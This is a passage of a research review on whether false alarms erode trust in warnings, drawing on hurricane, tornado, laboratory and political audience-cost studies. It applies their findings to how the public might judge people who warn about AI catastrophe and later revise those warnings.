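| Bonnie | August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
| Dennis | August–September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd | September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene | October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

These people evacuated in the greatest numbers for Hurricane Floyd, even though it came after a run of near misses, because it was by far the most powerful storm. Their evacuation rate mostly rose and fell with wind speed, whereas a simple cry-wolf effect would have made it decline steadily.

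The 84% is probably too high for the county as a whole. The rate was 62% among the Horry County residents in the random telephone survey, and people who agree to follow-up surveys about hurricanes may worry about them more than their neighbours do. This self-selection matters less when comparing storms, since the same people answered about all six.

One comparison in the table does fit a cry-wolf effect. Dennis and Irene had similar peak winds, but 17% evacuated for Dennis, before Floyd, and only 7% for Irene, just after Floyd. Dow and Cutter did not analyse the difference. The two storms may have threatened the county to different degrees, or led to different official advice. If Floyd was the cause, the memory of sitting in traffic may have mattered as much as the missed landfall. Floyd could have made people expect evacuating to be harder without lowering their trust in the forecast.

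Floyd also did not turn people against precautionary evacuation. Between 83% and 87% said evacuating had been the right response, depending on the survey and the wording of the question. (Dow and Cutter report "over 90%" in their conclusion, but their table doesn't support that.) In Horry County, 27% thought the governor had overstated the risk of hurricanes, and the same share thought the Weather Channel had. But 57% thought the Weather Channel had got the risk "just right", compared with 39% for the governor.

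Memories of a real disaster probably helped to keep evacuation rates high. Across the whole coast, 17% of people who left for Floyd gave past experience as their main reason, compared with 7% of those who stayed. Past experience mattered most on the southern coast, and Dow and Cutter suggested that Hugo was the reason. People who have lived through a hurricane can weigh a near miss against that experience, but no audience for warnings of AI catastrophe has lived through such a catastrophe.

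### Deaths where false alarms are common

Tornado warnings give people minutes to respond, and most are false alarms. If false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, tornadoes should kill more people where the false-alarm ratio is high.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. A tornado expected to kill ten people in an area with an average ratio would therefore be expected to kill about 11 to 13 in an area with a moderately high one. They calculated the ratio over several different areas and periods and found the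 effect each time. Later papers do not always quote these figures correctly. Trainor and colleagues, citing an earlier article by the same two economists, give a range of 29% to 40%.

Deaths are only indirect evidence that people ignored warnings. They are what warnings are meant to prevent, and counting them doesn't depend on anyone's memory or wish to look sensible. But a victim may have slept through the siren, or believed the warning and had nowhere safe to go. Most American tornado deaths occur in the south-eastern states, where many people live in mobile homes, which offer little protection, and where the false-alarm ratio has recently been well above the national average. Unless a regression fully accounts for such differences, it will attribute to false alarms some deaths that were due to poor shelter. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also have both more false alarms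 and worse warnings when a tornado does come. Simmons and Sutter controlled for the strength and frequency of tornadoes and the length of the advance warning, but they could not observe whether anyone heard a warning and dismissed it.

Even if the effect is real, it may not be a good reason for forecasters to issue fewer warnings. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the fall in the national false-alarm ratio over the period they studied had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. They also found that longer advance warning saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading advance warning for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

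From about 2012, forecasters issued tornado warnings less readily. In 2017, The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that false alarms had fallen, but that forecasters were missing more tornadoes and giving people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit because tornadoes were more likely to kill people in places with many false alarms. He may be right, but his own earlier estimates suggest that the lives saved by greater trust could be lost again through missed and late warnings.

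### What people did when the warning came

Trainor and colleagues surveyed people in the affected county within about a month of each of the 17 weather events they studied, asking whether they had taken any protective action. People were less likely to have acted where the official false-alarm ratio was high.

In the regression, the coefficient for the county's ratio was −0.020, with a p-value of 0.003, which means that a link this strong would rarely arise by chance. A coefficient like this means little until one knows its unit. Trainor and colleagues entered the ratio as a percentage, so −0.020 is the change in the logarithm of the odds of acting for each percentage point. For a ten-point rise in the ratio, the odds are multiplied by

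exp(−0.020 × 10) = exp(−0.20) ≈ 0.82

The odds of acting are therefore about 18% lower. If half the households in one county would act on a warning, about 45% would act in an otherwise identical county with a ratio ten points higher.

Trainor and colleagues found that, compared with doing nothing, a ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio lowered the odds of taking shelter, the response most likely to save a life, by about 39%. It lowered the odds of seeking information or protecting property by about 24%. Other differences between households mattered more than a ten-point difference in the ratio. Lacking a family emergency plan reduced the odds of taking any action by as much as a rise of 38 or 39 points in the ratio would.

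The finding is less certain than its small p-value makes it look. Everyone interviewed after a given event lived in the same county and so had the same false-alarm ratio. That left only about 17 ratios to compare, and an ordinary regression that treats all 804 people as independent will understate the uncertainty. The regression also left out the strength of the storm, even though Riley County, Kansas, had a violent tornado and Denver had a warning but no tornado. If the counties with high ratios happened to face weaker storms, their residents had a good reason to do less, regardless of past false alarms.

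Trainor and colleagues also did not find the intermediate steps of the cry-wolf effect. People who thought false alarms were frequent were no less likely to act than others. People who trusted their local forecasters were somewhat more likely to act, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers acknowledged that parts of the causal explanation were still missing.

### Justified and unjustified false alarms

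Most of Trainor's respondents defined a false alarm as either a justified warning that doesn't come true or an unjustified one. Those who described a justified warning usually pointed to the weather, such as "a funnel cloud that never touched down", or to the limits of forecasting. Those who described an unjustified one sometimes mentioned a spotter who had mistaken something else for a tornado. Smaller groups described a siren test or a faulty system, or could not define the term, and 2.3% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

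More than 80% of the answers included the idea of a predicted event that did not happen. Over three-quarters of those also mentioned blame or responsibility, although nobody had asked about either.

People who defined a false alarm as unjustified were neither more nor less likely to have taken protective action than those who defined it as justified. In a simple correlation, people who used the unjustified definition thought false alarms were slightly more common, but in a regression that controlled for other factors, they thought false alarms were less common. Trainor and colleagues found the regression result hard to interpret. The question was a poor test of whether the distinction affects how people respond to the next warning, because it asked for a definition, and someone who defines false alarms as baseless warnings may never have had one from the local forecaster.

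The official statistics don't distinguish close calls from false alarms. A tornado warning counts as a false alarm if a tornado touches down just outside the warned area or shortly after the warning expires, or if nobody can confirm that a tornado occurred. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) argued in *False alarms and close calls* that the official measure therefore misrepresents both the number of real false alarms and forecasters' skill. They proposed replacing the division into hits and failures with a continuum of accuracy.

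South Carolina's residents may have been patient with false alarms partly because the storms were close calls. Hurricanes Bertha, Fran and Floyd struck a neighbouring state, and residents could see from the damage on television that the threat had been real. A person who evacuates and then learns that the storm came ashore 100 miles away has some evidence that the warning was justified. The same evacuation order would have looked more like a mistake if the storm had faded far out at sea.

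The official false-alarm ratio may also differ from residents' own impressions. A resident who hears of a tornado ten miles away may regard the warning as correct even if the tornado fell outside the warned area. Another may count an official hit as a false alarm because the tornado missed her street. The Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a warning was false or publicise the ratio for each area, so residents have to judge from what they see and hear. By contrast, when forecasters soften their warnings about AI, newspapers may report the change in a headline.

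### No effect in the Southeast

The largest of these studies, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no sign of a cry-wolf effect. The researchers ran four online surveys in 12 south-eastern states in summer 2016, with 4,162 participants. They matched each person's postcode to the county's record of tornado warnings over the previous five years, and asked whether the person had taken any physical action, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies, after receiving a tornado alert.

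Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether its residents had acted. As in Trainor's survey, people did not know how often their local warnings were wrong. On average they estimated the ratio at 39%, while the official average for their counties was 87% to 88%, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual ratios. They rated the accuracy of tornado alerts at about 65%, but people who thought false alarms were common were no more likely than others to call the alerts inaccurate.

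People who believed false alarms were more frequent were also more likely to have acted on warnings. An increase of ten percentage points in the perceived false alarm ratio was associated with about 8% higher odds of acting, and the same increase in perceived accuracy with about 17% to 19% higher odds. Lim and colleagues called the first result counterintuitive and left it to later research. One explanation is that people discover false alarms by taking shelter. A family that has sat in a hallway during three warnings will remember that nothing happened, while a family that slept through them may not know there were any. If so, people noticed more false alarms because they acted on warnings, and the survey is not evidence that false alarms led them to act.

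Lim and colleagues also asked participants how a false alarm would affect them. 57.9% agreed that it would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions. But 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do, 44.3% said they would be more critical of later warnings, and 38.3% said they would second-guess them. These groups must overlap. Someone can pay closer attention to the next warning and also check it more carefully, as the hurricane evacuees did with the Weather Channel. When a tornado is minutes away, however, taking time to check may be dangerous even if the person eventually takes shelter.

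When a warning turned out to be false, participants reported much more relief and gratitude than during the warning, and much less fear. They did not report more anger, contrary to what the fable would suggest. This reaction is plausible for a weather hazard, where a false alarm means that one's house is still standing and taking shelter took half an hour. It is less likely when the precaution was expensive or someone appears to have benefited from the alarm.

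Among people who had not acted on a past alert, 32.9% said they did not believe the storm was a threat, and 11.3% did not believe the alert was accurate. Another 21.3% said previous experience suggested they were not in danger. Some of them were presumably thinking of false alarms, while others may have come through a real storm unhurt. Lim and colleagues concluded that worries about complacency may be exaggerated, and advised forecasters undecided about a tornado warning to issue it.

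### The case for lost trust

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) examined more of the sequence from false alarm to response than the other studies did. In a large regional survey, they asked residents how accurate they thought tornado warnings were, how much they trusted the National Weather Service, and how they would respond to a hypothetical warning. People who thought the system made more errors trusted the Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves. The researchers also compared the answers with official records and found that people's views of accuracy depended partly on the warnings and tornadoes they had experienced.

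In this study, both false alarms and missed events damaged trust. A forecaster who stays silent to protect his credibility may therefore lose it when a tornado arrives without warning. Someone who reassures people about AI and escalates only after something has gone wrong may lose credibility in the same way. Most discussions of crying wolf consider only false alarms.

However, Ripberger and colleagues did not observe anyone responding to a real warning. They also correlated answers to the same survey, which leaves the direction of cause uncertain. People who already distrust the government may remember the Weather Service's mistakes and forget its successes, so their distrust would cause them to think it is less accurate. Trainor and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem in their data, where people with more trust in local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer.

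### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as a false alarm and as a response.

| Study | False alarms | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio | Deaths and injuries | More where the ratio is higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official county ratio | Action in a recent event | Less where the ratio is higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Action in a recent event | No clear link |
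| Lim and colleagues | Official county ratio | Action after a past alert | No clear link |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Action after a past alert | Slightly more when perceived as frequent |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | Intended action | Less when perceived as inaccurate, through lower trust |

Perceived and official false alarm ratios are nearly unrelated in two of these studies, so results for one cannot confirm or refute results for the other. But two rows of the table both compare official county ratios with reported behaviour, and their results still conflict.

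Limited data alone don't easily explain that disagreement. In Trainor's survey, a ten-point rise in the ratio changed the odds of acting by between −29% and −6%. The ranges for the two pairs of surveys by Lim and colleagues are −3% to +15% and −6% to +13%. These are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors, and they show how far chance alone could plausibly have moved each result. Trainor's range hardly overlaps the other two, which would be surprising if both studies had measured the same effect equally well.

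They probably did not. The intervals in Trainor's study are too narrow, for the reason already given, and Lim and colleagues' county ratios are a poor measure of what residents had experienced. Participants' counties had received an average of about 12 or 13 warnings in five years. In a county with 12 warnings, one tornado gives a false alarm ratio of 92%, and two give 83%. The second tornado lowers the ratio by eight points but may not change residents' attitudes to warnings at all. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been a false alarm, so the ratio could not distinguish among them. Such noise tends to hide a real effect, and an effect might also level off once nearly all warnings are false.

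The studies also differ in how much they relied on memory. Trainor's respondents described an event from the past few weeks. Lim and colleagues asked about alerts that could be much older, so people may have remembered acting more sensibly than they did. Lim and colleagues recommended that later surveys begin immediately after a tornado. Ripberger's respondents reported only what they intended to do. Intentions can have some predictive value. Of the Horry County residents who said in 1998 that their next decision would depend on a storm's severity, 85% left for Floyd. But people have days to carry out a plan before a hurricane, much longer than they have before a tornado.

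Region could matter too. Trainor and colleagues surveyed places as different as Oklahoma and the Bronx, whereas Lim and colleagues surveyed only the Southeast and warned against applying their results elsewhere. Lim and colleagues noted that a survey of Nebraska undergraduates had found the opposite of their own result, with students who perceived more false alarms less likely to seek shelter. Region may not explain this difference, because students in Nebraska and adults in the Southeast differ in many other ways.

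During a hurricane, people can compare forecasts for days, and Dow's respondents relied heavily on what they learned that way. They have to take a tornado warning largely on trust, so the warner's record should matter more, and the stronger evidence for a cry-wolf effect does come from tornadoes. AI warnings are more like tornado warnings in that few people can examine the dangers of advanced AI for themselves. But people have years to look for other opinions about AI, much as they can compare forecasts before a hurricane. We can only guess which similarity matters more.

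To show that false alarms make warnings less effective over time, researchers have to follow the same people through several warnings. The Horry County survey did this, and its respondents evacuated in the largest numbers after several near misses. The tornado surveys compared different people in different places at one time. Only experiments that assign false alarms at random can properly separate their effect from other differences between counties or storms. Some guidance nevertheless treats the question as settled. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) states that warnings of hazards with high false-alarm ratios become less effective at prompting early action over time.

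## Laboratory and field experiments on false alarms

Surveys of storm warnings cannot fully separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning participants to receive accurate or inaccurate warnings. The two groups will then be alike on average in every other respect, so any later difference in behaviour that is too large to be chance must come from the warnings.

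In a laboratory game, the experimenter also knows the true risk on every occasion, and can easily calculate whether a participant's choice was a mistake. A hurricane survey can show that someone stayed at home, but it is harder to tell whether staying was a mistake given what forecasters knew at the time.

### More and fewer false alarms

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to keep a town's roads free of ice. Each night the students saw a forecast temperature and a computer's advice on whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of pretend money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Salting therefore saved money on average whenever the chance of a freeze was above the cost-loss ratio of 20%.

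*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc's doctoral thesis (2014), analyses the results of 354 students who played through 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. To vary the number of false alarms, LeClerc changed the level of risk at which the computer advised salting. Half of those who got advice also saw the probability of a freeze, and a control group got only the temperature forecast. After each simulated month, students rated their trust in the forecasts from one to six. LeClerc measured compliance by comparing how often students followed the advice with how often the control group made the same choices without it. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

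| Risk at which the computer advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes missed | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

When the computer advised salting at 10% instead of 20%, it raised nine more false alarms, and trust was lower by about a third of a standard deviation and compliance by about half of one. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the researchers considered the effect moderate and knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions.

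The false-alarm ratio rose only from 64% to 68%, which seems too little to explain the whole drop in compliance. At the 10% setting, the computer advised salting on 56 of 60 nights, so its advice hardly ever changed and was not much use. The advice was also bad on the 11 extra nights, when the chance of a freeze was too low to justify the cost of salting, and students who ignored it then were right. But they must also have ignored some good advice, because their decisions were worse overall than those of students who got the 20% advice.

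The experiment also tested Roulston and Smith's suggestion that a forecaster facing an intolerant audience should warn less often. Among students who saw no probabilities, raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At 40% the computer raised few false alarms but missed 11 of the 18 freezes. It received the highest trust ratings, but its advice had no influence on average. A warner who stays silent to protect his credibility could likewise end up with people who say they trust him but don't use his advice.

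Adding the probability of a freeze worked better than reducing false alarms. With the computer set at 20%, compliance was 1.20 among students who saw the probability and 1.11 among those who didn't. Students who saw the probability also made better decisions and had higher trust (2.83 against 2.42), although chance could explain the difference in trust.

LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, which was $1,000 for salting and $5,000 times the chance of a freeze for not salting. Students who got advice without probabilities averaged $1,052 a night, so they would have done better by salting every night regardless of the forecast and advice. With probabilities, the average was $1,002.

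### Recommendations and probabilities

Bolton and Katok studied the format of a warning more directly, with a simpler game. In each of 100 rounds, a student receives 150 tokens and may lose 100 of them. She can take the risk or pay a fixed amount to avoid it, 25 tokens for half the students and 75 for the other half. All the students know that the chance of a loss varies from round to round and averages 50%.

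A student with no other information expects to lose 50 tokens a round by taking the risk. Her default action should therefore be to pay if protection costs 25 and to take the risk if it costs 75. A forecast for the round may give her a reason to do the opposite. If protection costs 75, for example, she should pay only when the chance of a loss is above 75%.

Bolton and Katok randomly assigned 240 students to eight groups of 30, four at each of two costs. At each cost, one group received no forecasts, one saw the probability of a loss in each round, one received only a recommendation to pay or take the risk, and one received both the probability and the recommendation. The recommendation always followed from the probability, so a perfectly rational student would have done equally well with either. The table shows how often students took the better action.

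| Forecast | Default was better, cost 75 | Default was better, cost 25 | Departing from the default was better, cost 75 | Departing from the default was better, cost 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 70% | 22% | 28% |
| Probability | 81% | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| Recommendation | 86% | 87% | 62% | 68% |
| Both | 83% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

Bare recommendations worked slightly better than probabilities when they told students to keep to the default, but much worse when they told students to depart from it. Giving both a recommendation and a probability kept most of the benefit of each. The pattern was nearly the same at both costs of protection, although departing from the default meant buying protection in one game and giving it up in the other. The students therefore found it hard to follow advice to do something unusual without a number to justify it, and were not simply reluctant to pay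 for safety.

The default in an expensive game is to carry on, and a campaigner who asks a government to halt AI development is asking it to depart from that default. Someone who tells an already cautious audience that the danger has receded may have the same difficulty persuading it to relax.

Bolton and Katok attribute much of the weakness of recommendations given without probabilities to false alarms. If protection costs 75 and the chance of a loss is 80%, paying is the right choice, but one time in five no loss will follow. A student who saw the 80% knew this could happen, while one who was told only to pay may conclude that the adviser was wrong. The instructions said that the advice was best on average and could fail in any single round, but this general caution was evidently less effective than showing the probability each round.

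To test this explanation, the researchers examined whether students who had seen more wrong forecasts became less willing to depart from the default, and found that they did. In the regression, each wrong forecast lowered the odds of departing from the default, when that was the better choice, by about 5% for students who saw probabilities and about 9% for those who got only recommendations. Practice had the opposite effect, as students generally improved at the game. Wrong forecasts did not make students less likely to follow forecasts that favoured the default. Students who stopped believing the forecaster apparently did what they would have done without a forecast.

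However, false alarms explain only part of the gap between 62% and 88%. In a fuller regression, students with bare recommendations were less willing to leave the default regardless of how many wrong forecasts they had seen. Students were reluctant to follow advice either to take the risk or to pay when it meant leaving the default. Bolton and Katok also considered whether students disliked risk more than the recommendations assumed, but that would have made them reluctant only to follow advice to take the risk.

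Bolton and Katok counted as a "false alarm" any forecast that turned out wrong, including one that favoured taking the risk just before a loss, which most people would call a missed event. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as the paper's benchmarks imply, about 31 forecasts in 100 would be wrong when protection cost 75. About 28 of those would be missed events, and only about three would be false alarms in the ordinary sense. With the cheaper protection, the proportions are reversed. The cry-wolf effect appeared at both costs and was somewhat stronger at the higher one, so the regression is better evidence that errors of any kind make people return to their default than that people punish unneeded warnings in particular.

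The students also had no good reason to react as they did, because the probabilities were correct. Stating a probability reduced the cry-wolf effect, but even students who saw the exact probabilities became less responsive to them after errors.

### Explaining the advice

Bolton and Katok tested whether an adviser could explain the reasoning once and then leave out the numbers, which might help if the trouble with bare recommendations is that they hide the risk. The participants were 118 students at another university, and protection cost 75 for all of them. Some learned that the advice came from comparing that cost with the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.

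The explanation did not significantly increase how often students took the better action, but according to the regression, it weakened the effect of earlier errors by about two-fifths. Stating the probability weakened that effect by nearly two-thirds. Giving students both the explanation and the probability worked no better than giving them the explanation alone.

LeClerc had even less success with explanations in an earlier version of the road-salting game. He told some students how the computer worked out its advice and why following it would benefit them in the long run, but they did no better than the others. On average, students followed the advice for only three nights before abandoning it. The research also suggests that early mistakes are particularly damaging, because students' trust did not recover when a run of inaccurate forecasts came before a run of more accurate ones.

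Stating the probability may make people less likely to act on warnings of unlikely disasters. In the earlier road-salting game, protection was worth buying whenever the chance of a freeze was above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a forecast temperature. They may have thought a one-in-five chance was not worth acting on, even though the penalty was six times the cost of salt.

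A person who warns of a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI may get the same reaction. LeClerc recognized this problem and considered comparing the risk with its usual level, as doctors do when they say that smokers are several times more likely to get lung cancer. He noted that such comparisons can make people too cautious, because a risk several times larger than a tiny one may still be tiny. AI catastrophe also has no usual level of risk to use in such a comparison.

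### False alarms and missed events

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) separated the two kinds of error that Bolton and Katok had mixed. Its 2,000 participants were British residents recruited online. In each of ten imaginary seasons, they each had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the weather turned extreme. They saw a forecast probability of extreme weather, with a warning attached if it was 60% or more, and stated the most they would pay for protection.

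The computer then set a random price. Anyone who had offered at least that much paid the computer's price for protection instead of their own offer, so they had no reason to understate its value to them. Measuring an amount instead of a yes or no let the researchers detect people who still heeded a warning but took it less seriously.

For nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, one received forecasts with too many warnings, and one received forecasts with too few. Participants did not know which kind they had. In the tenth season all the forecasts were accurate, so any remaining difference between the groups came from their earlier experience. The computer assigned people to groups in rotation as they finished reading the instructions, so assignment was not strictly random. But participants did not know about the rotation and could not choose their group, and the groups had similar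 backgrounds.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Warnings that were false | Extreme seasons among those without a warning | Offer in season ten if warned | Offer in season ten if not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 25% | 27% | 330 | 170 |
| Too many warnings | 58% | 82% | 305 | 170 |
| Too few warnings | 81% | 55% | 349 | 202 |

When they were warned again, people who had received too many warnings offered 25 points less than the accurate group, a small cry-wolf effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. They were arguably too forgiving, since they reduced their offers by only 8% even though extreme weather had followed just 42% of their earlier warnings, compared with 75% in the accurate group. Without a warning, they offered the same as the accurate group, so false alarms had made them take warnings less seriously but had not made them distrust the absence of a warning.

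The group that had received too few warnings offered more than the accurate group, both with and without a warning. The researchers had predicted that missed events would reduce trust in the whole system and so weaken the response to a later warning. Both inaccurate systems did lower trust, but people who had experienced missed events still offered 19 points more when a warning came. They had presumably learned that the forecaster tended to understate the danger, so they took a warning from it as a sign that they needed protection.

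This result is encouraging for someone who once played down the danger of AI and now raises the alarm. In the tornado survey by Ripberger and colleagues, however, missed events were associated with less willingness to take shelter. The difference may arise because survey respondents can distrust the Weather Service without thinking it always errs in the same direction. The effect in the online experiment was also the smallest of the three detected, at 0.15 standard deviations, and participants had just experienced the extreme seasons that the forecasts missed. Someone who raises the alarm about AI before any disaster has happened cannot count on the audience having learned that his earlier reassurances were wrong.

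The table also gives reason to doubt that the false-alarm ratio measures what people experience. The ratio was highest, at 81%, for the group that received too few warnings, but this group also responded most strongly to the last one. Its members had seen only one or two warnings in nine seasons, so a ratio of 81% meant about one false alarm each. The group with too many warnings had seen about four false alarms each. People may respond more to the number of false alarms, or to whether a source generally overstates or understates the risk, than to the percentage of its warnings that turn out to be false. Either would help explain why county ratios have predicted behaviour inconsistently in tornado surveys.

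False alarms in the first three seasons reduced offers in the tenth season about as much as false alarms in the last three, but recent missed events affected offers more than early ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. If the pattern holds outside the experiment, a warner who raises a false alarm early will not recover simply by waiting.

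Participants in every group still offered more when the stated probability was higher, and that probability affected their offers more than the forecasts they had received before. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues took this as a reason to include probabilities in forecasts. But all their participants saw probabilities, so the experiment cannot show how much worse they would have responded without them. The evidence for that comparison comes from the road-salting study and from Bolton and Katok. The group that had received too few warnings was also less sensitive to the stated probability once a warning came, offering a relatively high sum even when the probability was near the bottom of the range.

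### Alarms in daily life

People in these games expected a forecast every few seconds, whereas a real alarm interrupts whatever else they are doing. *Check or reject?* (von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real conditions by having participants keep a fire-warning app on their phones for two weeks. In the first trial, with 265 app users, false alarms reduced how trustworthy people found the app, their motivation and their willingness to keep using it. The researchers also tried to make people feel less personally responsible for responding, as they might if others had received the same alarm, but this had no negative effect.

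The app was part of a German project to protect historic buildings. Universität Münster's *Schlussbericht zu Nr. 3.2* (2024), the final report on its share of the work, explains why the plan allowed for false alarms. Very sensitive detectors can find a fire while it is small enough for a trained staff member to put out, but they also react to many things that are not fires. Sending every alarm to the fire brigade was impractical because German brigades already answered more false alarms than real fires. The designers therefore needed helpers who would keep checking even though most checks would find nothing.

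A second trial tested ways to keep 58 app users motivated. Fire-safety training helped, but adding game-like features to the app did not. The training may have worked partly by teaching people why a sensitive alarm has to be wrong so often. However, it also made them more confident that they could put out a fire, and people who know what to do have less reason to ignore an alarm, even if they doubt it.

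Studies of drivers are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored warning sounds about road hazards whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In one, drivers benefited from an unreliable system because they had learned not to depend on it and so coped better when it missed a hazard. Drivers can look at the road, so they may depend less on warnings than the players of these games did.

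LeClerc mentions another possible remedy in a review of earlier research, which found that people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. A driver whose collision alarm sounds as he passes a parked car can see why it went off and need not conclude that it is broken. A forecaster can similarly explain which trend misled him, but his audience has to take the explanation on trust.

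### Graded alerts

A warning system can also avoid some apparent errors by having more than two levels. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that people lose patience fastest when they take each alert as a prediction of a volcanic eruption. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. People don't generally consider a high fire-danger rating a false alarm just because no fire occurred.

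The argument is plausible and fits Bolton and Katok's finding that hidden uncertainty makes errors more costly, but it is not experimental evidence. The closest test among the fire-app studies coloured the app's display by the probability of a fire. According to the project's final report, reminders and graphics with this colour scheme made the app seem more trustworthy. That result is about impressions of the app and does not show that people would respond better after a long run of amber alerts.

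If a graded alert stays at "high" for years without an event, people may also come to treat "high" as normal and wait for "extreme" before acting. That would be reasonable if "high" never required them to do anything. A graded system is more useful when each level calls for a more demanding precaution than the one below it, because people then have less reason to resent a low-level alert that isn't followed by an event. For AI, a low level might call for safety tests and a high one for a halt in training.

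### How far the experiments apply to AI

A loss in Bolton and Katok's game cost a student ten cents. People with their lives at stake might forgive more false alarms, since one missed event would be so much worse. But the precautions that campaigners want against AI are far more expensive than road salt, and people may forgive fewer false alarms when each one is expensive. The experiments cannot show which effect would be larger. They also let each person buy her own protection, which no individual can do against an AI catastrophe.

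Participants usually learned within seconds whether a forecast had been right and then received another, whereas it may take years to learn whether a warning about AI was right. Each error in these games had a small estimated effect, which built up over dozens of forecasts. A prominent person warning about AI makes only a few memorable predictions, so a single failure may be far more noticeable than one wrong round in a hundred. Multiplying the laboratory effect of one error by the number of failed AI predictions would therefore give a meaningless figure.

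The warnings in these experiments came from computers or from researchers who had nothing to gain by exaggerating. The students could think the road-salting advice was poor, but they had little reason to think it was dishonest. The experiments therefore mainly measure lost trust in a source's competence. An AI company that warns about its own products may seem to be advertising their power, and a campaigner may seem to be raising funds. If a warning from such a source proves false, the audience may also doubt the speaker's honesty, and these experiments don't measure how much that would add to the loss of trust.

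The forecasters in these experiments also never revised a forecast. Each warning stood until the night or season it covered had passed and it had proved right or wrong. The experiments therefore cannot show how an audience judges someone who, like Kokotajlo, revises a forecast before its date.

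## Experiments on leaders and scientists who change position

Political scientists have studied how people judge speakers who go back on what they said. The speaker is usually an American president who takes back a threat of war or a promise to stay out of one.

### Threats that leaders do not carry out

A leader who threatens war and then does nothing may lose support at home. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost. James Fearon, who formalised the idea in 1994, argued that it gives other countries a reason to believe a threat, since a leader who would lose a lot of support by backing down has good reason not to bluff.

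If Fearon is right, audience costs are hard to observe in real crises. Leaders who expect heavy punishment for an empty threat will seldom make one, so those who do back down will mostly be leaders who expected little punishment. Nomikos (2019) gives this as the reason for using experiments in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*. The record of reversals on AI probably has the same bias. People who expect ridicule for softening a warning may say nothing, so the reversals on record would come mainly from people with a good explanation or little to lose.

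*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used a survey about a fictional crisis in which one country had invaded another. In some versions, the American president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In others, he threatened to intervene and then didn't. Approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The loss appeared under a wide range of conditions and was larger the further the president had escalated. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that 72% of those who explained their disapproval said the president had said one thing and done another. The figure falls to 61% when people who also thought he had incompetently misread the situation are excluded.

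The result also holds outside the United States. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) repeated four well-known international relations experiments, including one on audience costs, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, and found that all four generalised well. Among 2,004 Brazilians, the estimated audience cost was more than ten times its standard error, according to the supplement to *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the speaker in the audience-cost scenario was still a national leader dealing with a military crisis.

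### The cost of the warning and the cost of the retreat

Only one of Tomz's two presidents threatened a war and then changed course, and some people will have disliked the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call this disapproval a belligerence cost and designed an experiment to separate it from disapproval of the inconsistency. Their results suggest that the traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. The pattern varied considerably with the leader's constituency.

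Studies of AI warnings also need to separate the trust lost by giving a warning from the trust lost by revising it. Suppose a survey describes a scientist differently to three groups. The first group reads that she has never warned about AI, and 60% trust her. The second reads that she has warned of a catastrophe within a few years and stands by it, and 45% trust her. The third reads that she gave the same warning but now thinks the danger is further off, and 40% trust her. Trust is 20 percentage points lower in the third group than in the first, but she lost 15 of those points by giving the warning and only five by revising it.

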